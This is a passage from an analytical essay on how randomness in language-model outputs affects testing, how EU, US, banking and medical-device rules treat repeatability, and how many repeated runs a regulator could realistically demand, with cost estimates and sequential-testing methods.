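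A right to a second run, as a form of appeal, would mainly help people whose results vary between runs. If everyone rejected in the example used it, group B's selection rate would rise from 50% to 75%, while group A's would stay at 50%. If only confident or well-advised people asked for another run, they would get the advantage. If people could ask as often as they liked, nearly everyone in group B would eventually be selected, whether or not they were qualified.

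Running the model again doesn't help a person it has rejected if it gives the same answer each time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5-9B on 30 questions about contracts under four request set-ups. Repeats within each set-up agreed, but accuracy ranged from 67% to 83% depending on the set-up. Across all 12 requests, the model gave the same answer to 20 of the questions, and four of those answers were wrong every time.

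The company could use a different model for the second run, but that might change the standard as well as the random variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, found that scores differed two to four times as much between grading models as between runs of one model. In an extreme case from Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five models advised people whether to break a contract when they had a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other side. In the version for people who weren't lawyers, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. An appeal from one to the other would almost always reverse the advice, without showing that the original was a mistake.

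All three remedies leave a stable bias in place. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders of chatbot answers at temperature zero. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but favoured answers in a particular position. They scored 0.192 and 0.125 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 0.5 means always choosing the same position, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002.

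The same fault can keep someone from getting a job. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) had four models choose between two résumés, and all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. With two of the models, the stronger résumé lost more than half the time when it came first. Repeating the comparison, taking a vote across runs or waiting for the answer to change wouldn't help that applicant much, because the order stays the same.

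The company could run each pair in both orders and ask a person to decide if the winner changes, since that shows the model hasn't found a clear difference. The same approach works for names, ages or anything else that shouldn't matter, as long as someone thinks to vary it. It won't reveal a mistake that the model makes about everyone, such as GPT-4.1's refusal to follow the Wyoming rule. The company needs cases with known correct answers to find that kind of mistake.

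## What existing rules and guidance ask for

The main AI rules and guidance documents don't specify how many times a company should repeat a test. The EU has relevant binding rules, but the detailed advice on repeated runs is voluntary. Most of that advice is about measuring a model soundly, and hardly any of it requires a model to give the same answer twice.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, even if the company is outside the EU (Article 2, in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Many of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently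 in those respects" throughout their lifecycle.

The phrase "in those respects" refers back to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the wording only weakly supports a strict reading of "consistently", under which the same input must always produce the same output. If a system decides 97% of benefit claims correctly in both January and June, its accuracy is consistent, even if a few claimants would get a different decision on a second run. A system that always repeats its decisions but drops to 90% accuracy after an update is not consistent in this sense.

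Article 9 supports the same reading by requiring companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. Such a threshold allows for some failures, so the Act is closer to limiting the failure rate than to requiring identical answers. Fixing the threshold in advance also stops a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results.

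A claimant who lost by chance might still have an argument under Article 15, which also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Two opposite decisions on the same file look like an inconsistency. If the law entitles the claimant to the benefit, though, the refusal is wrong and already counts against the system's accuracy. The argument matters more in borderline cases, where both decisions might be defensible. No court has ruled on this, because the requirements don't apply yet.

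The EU AI Act requires companies to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't mention a margin of error or a number of runs, so a company could test its system once on 100 claims and publish a figure that differs by several percentage points from what a second run would give. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to reproduce an individual decision.

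The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish harmonised standards, which give technical detail on how to meet the requirements. One draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness.

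Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but regulators will presume that those that do have met the matching requirement. The standard could therefore settle in practice what "consistently" means. If it specified five runs per test item, most companies would probably do five, and any that did fewer would have to explain why that was enough.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies with the most advanced models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and they can show that they do so by signing a Code of Practice published by the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

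The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to run evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means someone who uses the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

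The Code's examples of evidence for internal validity include a large enough sample, measured statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size) and repeated evaluations under different conditions. Because these are only examples, a signatory that runs a test once doesn't automatically break the Code. But it needs other evidence that the result wasn't due to chance, and it's hard to see what that could be for a small difference between two models.

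The Code's reproducibility requirement applies to evaluation results, so a model whose answers vary between runs can still meet it if its overall scores are consistent.

The Code comes closest to addressing the model's own stability when it lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Signatories must consider it when they assess those risks, but the Code sets no limit on it. Occasional changes in a model's behavior could matter a great deal here if it runs part of an electricity grid, but would hardly matter if it writes birthday poems.

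### When a new model counts as no riskier than an old one

Noise matters most directly where the Code lets a signatory skip the independent outside evaluation otherwise required for a given risk. A signatory can do this if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already passed its risk assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower scores count as safer here because the benchmarks measure capabilities that someone could misuse.

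Suppose a company compares the models on five benchmarks and treats a difference of one percentage point as negligible, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which was typical in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The table shows how often two kinds of new model would pass. The last column shows the result the company would need on each benchmark to be 95% confident that the new model's true score is at most one point higher.

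| Runs of each model | Equally capable model passes all five benchmarks | Model 3 points more capable passes one benchmark | New model's score needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 2.5 points below the old model's |
| 5 | 45% | 2% | 0.6 points below |
| 10 | 70% | 0.1% | 0.1 points below |

If each benchmark is run only once, an equally capable model would usually fail the comparison, because at least one of its five scores would probably be too high by chance. The company would then be tempted to rerun the benchmarks until all five scores were low enough. A more capable model also has a fair chance of passing any one benchmark, which could hide the increase if only one of the five measures the dangerous skill.

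The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and other uncertainty. The last column shows one way to calculate such a margin. A company that runs each benchmark once has to show a clear drop in capability, while a company that runs it ten times needs only a roughly equal score. This is a sensible incentive because the burden of imprecise testing falls on the company that did it. However, the Code lets signatories decide how wide the margin should be and what counts as negligible. The calculation also covers only variation between runs, not whether the benchmarks include the right tasks.

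### NIST's draft and the Princeton comment

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement for repeated runs. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or test AI.

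The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 lists the number of trials per test item among the settings a tester can choose, and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Rabanser and colleagues based on their study of agents, objects to this and calls for repeated runs to be "a fundamental protocol requirement". The researchers argue that only repeated runs can show whether a model's failures stay the same or change from run to run.

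They also want NIST to warn against presenting a single run as proof that an agent is reliable, and to recommend reporting how much the results for each task vary. NIST's own risk-management framework partly supports this. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and one successful run does not show that an agent meets that definition.

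The comment is persuasive about agents that act alone, but requiring repeats for every benchmark would be too broad, since new questions often do more than repeats to make an average score precise. The requirement would make more sense if it depended on the claim. A company that says its agent can handle refunds unattended should have to repeat the refund tasks, while a company that reports an average exam score could give a margin of error instead.

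Benchmark mistakes are another reason to be careful with repeated runs. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, especially when testers compare an agent's confidence with its results. If an agent is confident and correct but the key is wrong, the test records the agent as overconfident, and repeating the task five times records the same false error five times. When the researchers removed faulty tasks from τ-bench, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

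NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, though a companion document, AI 800-3, deals with NIST's statistical methods for benchmark results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift means how much a model improves what a person can do.)

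The centre behind these drafts is unlikely to issue a binding American rule. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. But a supplier has to follow a voluntary guideline if a buyer writes it into their contract.

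### The international network's guidance

In July 2026, ten members of an international group, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, issued joint guidance for outside testers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the group's first document on best practice. The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves out most of the tests that matter for safety rules.

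The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* mainly covers existing tests of what a model can do. It excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of agents. It therefore gives no direct advice on measuring how often a chatbot gives out weapon instructions, although much of its guidance would still be useful. For agents, it refers testers to other work, including Rabanser and colleagues' study.

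Within its scope, the guidance tells testers to "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation", and warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero. It doesn't specify how many trials to run, but advises testers to weigh the number against their budget, try a small batch first and record what they chose.

The guidance also notes that how a tester combines repeated runs affects what the test measures. It mentions pass@k, majority votes and averages, and advises testers to choose the method that fits their purpose. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics, which is good advice because a majority vote can hide dangerous answers. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester who follows it can still choose a flattering measure and defend the choice in writing.

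Testers often adjust the prompt and settings to get a model's best performance, and the final score will be too high if it comes from the same questions they used for those adjustments. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. A smaller final test makes repeated runs more important. With a benchmark of 500 questions, the final test could have only 100, which raises the largest possible standard deviation between runs from about 2.2 percentage points to 5. Running the 100 questions five times brings it back to about 2.2, but the score still covers only those 100 questions.

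The guidance is more demanding about records. Testers should keep every input and output, the grader's log, the model version and the name of the company that served it. They should also compare a model grader's verdicts with those of people on a representative sample. With these records, someone else could check whether a changed result came from the model, the grader or the serving software.

### What bank supervisors require

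Bank supervisors have not always required the identical answers that the finance industry demands. Banks have long used models that depend on random numbers. To price a complicated option, for example, a bank may simulate 10,000 random paths for the share price and average the results. Another run with a different seed gives a slightly different price. Using four times as many paths halves the typical difference, so the bank can make the error as small as it needs.

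For years, the main American guidance on models used by banks was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for people independent of the developers to check a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. It also recommended changing the inputs slightly, because an unexpectedly large change in the output can mean the model is unstable. This resembles rephrasing a prompt to see whether a language model's answer changes, though SR 11-7 didn't require identical outputs.

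In April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. American banks therefore have less specific direction on language models than on older kinds of model, though their general duty to manage risk still applies. The Bank of England's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that writes assessments.

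The option pricing example doesn't justify every kind of variation, because the bank uses the average of thousands of paths, while a customer whose loan application goes through a language model once gets the equivalent of a single path. A closer precedent would be a bank that ran each loan application through the model several times, measured how often the decision changed and set a limit on that rate.

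Banks also have a binding rule that limits how often a model may fail. Under the international Basel standards, which national regulators turn into law, a bank that uses its own model to calculate capital for trading risks must estimate a daily loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the days when losses exceeded the estimate over about 250 trading days. Up to four puts the bank in the green zone, five to nine puts it in the yellow zone and usually means it must hold more capital, and ten or more puts it in the red zone.

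These zones allow for chance. A correct model averages 2.5 such days a year, with an 89% chance of staying in the green zone and only about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red one. But this tolerance also means that bad models often pass. A model that fails 2% of the time, twice as often as it should, has a 44% chance of a green result. Supervisors accept this partly because they repeat the test continually and have a middle zone where they can respond without rejecting the model.

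A similar scheme could work for a language model in use if someone could check whether each of its decisions was right. Each trading day gives the bank's model a new input and an actual profit or loss to compare with its estimate. A benefits office would have to pay reviewers to check a sample of files, and they might disagree.

### Repeatability studies for medical devices

Medical-device rules come closest to requiring stable outputs. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software "to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". It covers software with a medical purpose, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis, but generally not an ordinary chatbot that someone asks about a rash. Tying the requirement to intended use leaves some room for variation. A program could probably comply if it worded its explanation differently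 each time, but it would be much harder to defend if it changed the diagnosis.

To assess repeatability, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which writes voluntary standards for medical tests, recommends that a laboratory measure the same sample twice in each of two sessions a day for 20 days. From the 80 results, the laboratory can work out how much of the variation arises within a session, between sessions and between days. For comparisons across laboratories, a common version uses three sites, five days and five measurements a day.

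Spreading the runs over days would be useful for language models too. A tester who ran the same prompt 80 times in one afternoon could not detect changes between days, such as those Suzuki found in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running it 80 times over 20 days costs no more in model use, although the company has to wait longer for the results.

For tests with a yes-or-no result, laboratories pay special attention to samples near the cut-off, since a sample far above it will come out positive almost every time. The equivalent for a language model is a prompt near the boundary between what it should answer and what it should refuse. A company that repeated only obviously harmless and obviously harmful prompts could report excellent repeatability without testing any difficult cases.

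With diagnostic software, repeating the test often means collecting the input again. A program that looks for eye disease in a photograph may give the same result whenever it receives the same file, but a second photograph of the same eye differs slightly in focus and lighting, which can change the diagnosis. American rules for this type of software require the manufacturer to measure how much performance varies with the user and the camera, provide confidence intervals, and justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. All three requirements are easy to adapt to language models, with rephrased prompts in place of new photographs and repeated runs in place of samples from one patient.

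Some American device rules go further and set a numerical limit that accounts for the size of the test. Manufacturers of one class of continuous glucose monitor, which people with diabetes wear on the skin, must compare its readings with blood measurements. For low glucose readings, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share that fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the blood value must be above 85%.

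If the readings were independent, a manufacturer with 100 of them would need at least 92 within the range, while one with 1,000 would need only about 87%. The rule doesn't set a number of readings, so a manufacturer with an accurate enough monitor can run a small study. The rule also sets separate limits for larger errors and doesn't allow the monitor to show a low level even once in the study when the patient's blood glucose is very high. A wearer who believed such a reading might eat sugar when they needed insulin.

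## How many repeats a regulator could realistically demand

A regulator could specify the result a company has to show rather than the number of runs, as the glucose-monitor rule does. It would still need to know roughly how many runs this would take and what they would cost. Both depend mainly on whether the regulator's rule covers a model's average failure rate or its behaviour on particular prompts.

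### More prompts or more runs

Suppose a tester puts n prompts to a model, runs each one K times and averages the results. The variance of the average is:

between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nK)

The between-item variance is how much the failure rate differs from prompt to prompt. The within-item variance is how much the result differs between runs of the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both parts of the formula, while adding runs per prompt shrinks only the within-item part.

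*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this formula to language models to work out when repeats stop helping. In one example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

The right calculation also depends on what the average is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the guidance document AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the first part of the formula disappears, because no other questions matter.

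The table shows the standard error for a hypothetical model that fails 10% of the time, with a between-item variance of 0.06 and a within-item variance of 0.03. The standard error is the typical gap between the measured failure rate and the true one.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error, these prompts only | Standard error, all similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, once each | 500 | 0.77 points | 1.34 points |
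| 500 prompts, five times each | 2,500 | 0.35 points | 1.15 points |
| 500 prompts, unlimited runs | no limit | 0 | 1.10 points |
| 2,500 prompts, once each | 2,500 | 0.35 points | 0.60 points |

The last column usually matters more for compliance, because customers won't ask the exact questions in the test. Using 2,000 extra runs to repeat the same 500 prompts improves that measure only slightly, far less than running 2,000 new prompts would.

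But only repeats can show whether a particular prompt is safe. A tester also needs some repeats to fill in the table, because a single run per prompt can't separate the 0.06 from the 0.03.

The new prompts can't be translations or rewordings of existing ones. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions consist of 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, when the correct figure was 1.62. A company that rewrote each of 500 prompts in five ways would have the same problem. If rewording a prompt didn't change its failure rate, the company's standard error would be 1.15 points, the same as if it had run each prompt five times.

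New prompts also cost money to write and check, which makes repeats more attractive than the table suggests. If a prompt costs c to write and a run costs r, the best number of runs per prompt is √[(c/r) × (within-item variance / between-item variance)]. At $10 per prompt and 2.4 cents per run, the best number is about 14. A budget of $5,000 would pay for 484 prompts run 14 times each, with a standard error of 1.13 points, compared with 1.34 for 499 prompts run once. For an agent task that costs $200 to build and $10 to run, the best number is about three.

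All of this assumes that the prompts resemble what customers ask. If they are realistic but come in the wrong proportions, the tester can re-weight the results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests. Suppose half of the test questions are about bills and half are about medicines, and the model fails on 1% of the bill questions and 6% of the medicine questions. The raw failure rate is 3.5%. If 80% of customers' questions are about bills and the rest are about medicines, the failure rate in use would be 2%.

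### NIST's mixed models

AI 800-3 also recommends a more elaborate way to estimate generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treat the questions as a random draw from a larger set. On 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower margins of error.

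Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark, even though the result was weak evidence that it would do better on similar questions outside the benchmark.

The same analysis shows why one fixed number of repeats wouldn't suit every test. The models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard task sets, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments to check for mistakes. On the tables, results were fairly consistent for each question but differed more between questions. The same question more often got different results on the logical arguments, so repeats would help more there.

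The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, for example about how the questions' difficulties are distributed. NIST points out that testers can check some of these assumptions. A regulator would probably do better to accept simple averages with correct margins of error, and let companies use mixed models if they publish the data.

### When another grader is worth more than another run

Repeats can't correct a grader that is too strict or too lenient. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three models grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Differences between repeated gradings accounted for less than 0.5%.

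Messing projected that three graders, each with three versions of the instructions, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one grader and one version, at nine times the cost. Five versions and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%.

This is strong evidence for using more than one grader. It's weaker evidence against repeating the test, because the repeats were new gradings of the same answers and couldn't measure how much the tested models' answers varied.

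### What the runs cost

By the rule for clean tests, showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time on one prompt takes about 300 runs without a failure. Showing it for each of 1,000 prompts takes about 300,000. The table gives the price of that many runs for short chat answers (500 tokens in and 500 out) and for long agent tasks. The chat prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, OpenAI's earlier price list for GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For the agent tasks, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a range of $5 to $15 per run.

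| Type of run | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of one run | Cost of 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.03 cents | $90 |
| Chat answer, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.6 cents | $1,800 |
| Chat answer, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2.4 cents | $7,200 |
| Complex agent task | | $5–15 | $1.5–4.5 million |

Most companies could afford 300,000 runs for chat. OpenAI halves the price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. Reasoning raises the cost, because the customer also pays for the tokens the model generates while reasoning. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 5,000 tokens per answer instead of 500, the total cost would be about $61,000.

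Testing a chatbot with long, fixed instructions would also cost more, but OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for text the model has recently processed. Instructions of 10,000 tokens would add $24,000 to the cost of the 300,000 runs at the full price and about $1,200 at the reduced one. The discount doesn't invalidate a repeat test, because the service reuses its processing of the instructions but the model still generates a new answer each time.

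Grading the answers may cost more than generating them. At one minute per answer, a person would need 5,000 hours to grade 300,000 answers, or about two and a half years of full-time work. So a model has to do nearly all the grading, with people checking a sample.

Repeating tests of agents can be expensive. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 programming attempts, or about 426,000 per attempt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, each attempt would cost $3.41 if all the tokens were ordinary input and $17 if they were all output. Simple agents can be much cheaper. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs on tasks such as customer support cost $227, or about three cents each.

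With 300,000 clean runs, the 95% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If all 1,000 prompts had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about 49 of them would still show no failures in 300 runs. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, a tester would need about 986 clean runs of each, or nearly a million in total. Running 300 different prompts once each, with no failures, would put the same 1% limit on the average failure rate for about $7.

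### Sequential testing

Testers can save many of these runs by looking at the results as they arrive and stopping when the answer is clear, but they have to correct for the extra looks. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, warn that ordinary margins of error are wrong if the tester keeps checking the results and uses them to decide when to stop. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm with a single look at the end, but about a 14% chance with five evenly spaced looks. Arviv and colleagues use a correction from medical trials that requires stronger evidence at every look, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

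They tested the method on results from 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping as soon as the margin of error reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark. They also describe stopping once a model is clearly above or below a set limit, which suits compliance better.

Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for this kind of decision in the 1940s. Suppose a regulator wants to tell prompts that fail at most 0.1% of the time from prompts that fail at least 1% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. The tester adds one point to a running score for each clean run and subtracts 254 for each failure. The prompt passes if the score reaches 326 and fails if it drops to −326 or below.

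Under Wald's method, a prompt that never fails passes after 326 runs, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 628. One failure raises the number of clean runs needed to pass from 326 to 580, and two failures within about the first 180 runs end the test with a rejection. A prompt that fails 10% of the time would usually be rejected after about 20 runs. In Bhardwaj's experiments with agents, Wald's method cut the number of runs by 78%. The method also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", if the money runs out before the score reaches either limit.

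Some sequential methods are much less suitable for rare failures. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are margins of error that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether a single prompt's failure rate is below a limit. By its formula, a prompt that never failed would need about 32,000 runs to show a rate below 1%, more than 100 times as many as in a test with a fixed number of runs. The formula works for any failure rate and isn't designed for very low ones. A regulator should therefore approve specific sequential methods rather than sequential testing in general.

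A related technique gives more runs to the prompts whose results vary. *Position* (2025) sets out a simple version, in which the tester runs every prompt a few times and then divides the remaining runs in proportion to each prompt's standard deviation. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts fail half the time and the other 90 fail 1% of the time. The best split of 1,000 runs is about 36 for each of the 10 and seven for each of the 90. This cuts the run-to-run variance of the average failure rate by 43% compared with running every prompt ten times.

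In practice the tester doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so the savings are smaller. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful version on six models and 18 groups of questions. With budgets of 8 to 64 runs per question, this version reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average. Perfect knowledge of the failure rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

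Giving more runs to the prompts whose results vary most is a good way to measure an average, but it can be dangerous in a safety test. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all five runs of a pilot. The simple version of the technique then estimates its standard deviation as zero and gives it no more runs. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every question at least one more run, but a single extra run has only a 2% chance of catching the failure. If the rule requires proof that each prompt is safe, the prompts that look stable need more runs too.

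### A graded requirement

Requiring 300 clean runs of every prompt would be affordable for a chatbot, too expensive for many agents, and unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as writing birthday poems. It makes more sense to require more evidence as the stakes rise. The scheme below is a proposal based on these studies. No regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are examples. Each level adds requirements to the one before. The costs assume 2.4 cents for a chat answer and $10 for an agent task.

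| Level | Extra testing | Extra runs | Cost for chat | Cost for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any product sold with a safety claim | 500 prompts once, and 100 of them four more times | 900 | $22 | $9,000 |
| 2. Decisions about people, or advice on health, law or money | 1,000 prompts in three wordings, twice each | 6,000 | $144 | $60,000 |
| 3. Failures that could kill or do other permanent harm | 3,000 new prompts once, and 100 critical prompts by Wald's method | about 36,000 | $860 | $360,000 |

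At level 1, the company would mostly have to publish the model version, temperature, standing instructions, safety filters, number of runs, and every test it carried out, including the ones that went badly. It should test with the same settings customers get. Anthropic, for example, sends many questions about biology or cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models, but companies that rent the model have to set up this fallback themselves. Two products built on the same model could therefore respond differently to the same dangerous question.

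The company would also report a margin of error, the result for each prompt and, as Princeton University's comment to NIST recommends, the worst outcomes. With these figures, a buyer can calculate the flip rate or pass^k instead of relying on the company's preferred measure. The 100 repeated prompts give a reasonable estimate of within-item variance.

Level 2 adds rephrasings, because the person affected may not use the test's wording. Two runs per wording are enough to estimate the ordinary variation between runs when averaged over 1,000 prompts. This level also adds a check on the grader, in which people could label 300 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Half would be answers the grader had passed and half answers it had failed. At two minutes per answer, this would take each person ten hours. The passed answers matter most, because they show whether the grader misses failures.

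Level 3 adds a limit on the failure rate, which the upper confidence bound has to meet. If 3,000 new prompts produce no serious failures, the average rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. On the 100 critical prompts, a single bad answer could be fatal, such as when someone in distress asks about a lethal dose. Each of these prompts would have to pass Wald's test, which takes far more runs than Larsen's suggested maximum of ten, because Larsen's runs only aim to match the majority label, which is much easier. A 1% failure rate on such a question would be unacceptable even if the prompt passed. The company should investigate any confirmed failure, even if the prompt goes on to pass.

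At every level, the company would test again after an update. If it gives the old and new versions the same prompts, it can compare them prompt by prompt, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. Miller calculates that this pairing cuts the variance of the comparison by a third when two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, a tester needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change.

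Companies that rent a model should also test on a schedule, because the provider may change it without telling them. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right department on Monday and only 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced update. A daily test of 100 requests would almost certainly catch a drop that large, and would cost $2.40 a day for short answers.

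### The cost to small firms

A small company may be unable to afford testing that a large one can. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* acknowledges this problem for academic groups with little computing power. For chat products, though, the runs cost far less than the prompts. Levels 1 and 2 together cost about $166 in model use, while writing 1,500 prompts at $10 each costs $15,000, plus the time of the people who check the grader.

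Small firms could share that work. A regulator or trade body could keep a common set of prompts for, say, benefits advice, and each firm would add a few hundred for its own product. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program that could help, in which developers have been able since July 2026 to submit models to NIST for testing on data they can't see, and outside experts can contribute the test data. A model's supplier could run the general tests once for all its customers, as long as each customer then tested its own settings.

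For agents, the objection is much stronger. All three levels would cost about $430,000 at $10 a run, and a small firm would have to pay part of this again after each major update. Bhardwaj suggests running some checks on recordings of past runs, which adds no model costs, but old recordings can't show how a changed agent will behave. The firm could also limit what the agent may do. If a person has to approve every refund above $50, the worst failures are smaller and the product may belong at a lower level. Some small firms would still have to stay out of the most dangerous uses. This would reduce competition, but it's hard to see why customers should bear more risk because a supplier is small.

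### Tests that don't match the product

A company could also pass by testing something other than what it sells. It could store good answers and return them for test prompts, or use a lower temperature and stricter filters during the test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Keeping the test prompts secret prevents the company from storing answers to them, unless someone leaks the prompts. The tester should also buy access as an ordinary customer would, without announcing the test, and spread the runs over several days and accounts. Afterwards, the regulator can compare the test answers with a sample from the company's records. If the product refuses 12% of borderline questions in the test but 4% of similar ones in normal use, the company should explain the difference.

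Honest companies can also get a misleading result by trying several versions of a test and reporting the best. Messing found that a design that averages over graders and wordings reduced the possible gain from such selection by about 43%. Because more than half of the possible gain remains, level 1 requires a company to disclose every test.

### Who decides the limit

No statistical method can determine whether the limit should be 1% or 0.1%, and critics can fairly object that a precise test of an arbitrary number only looks scientific. A regulator could start with levels 1 and 2, which contain no limit, and collect a few years of comparable results before setting one.

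A regulator setting a limit can start from the harm. A health chatbot that answers two million questions a year and fails seriously on 0.1% of them gives 2,000 dangerously bad answers a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people would do without the chatbot and how often a nurse on a telephone helpline makes similar mistakes. Princeton's comment recommends tying the limit to severity, as aviation does. These are political choices, and people can at least debate them if the limit is published.

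The regulator also has to decide how far below the limit a product's failure rate must be for it to pass. A product that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing a test that permits no failures. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives about 770 test cases instead of 300, and the product would still fail the test about half the time by chance. A strict limit therefore requires companies to achieve failure rates several times lower than the limit or pay for much longer tests.

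### Failures too rare to test for

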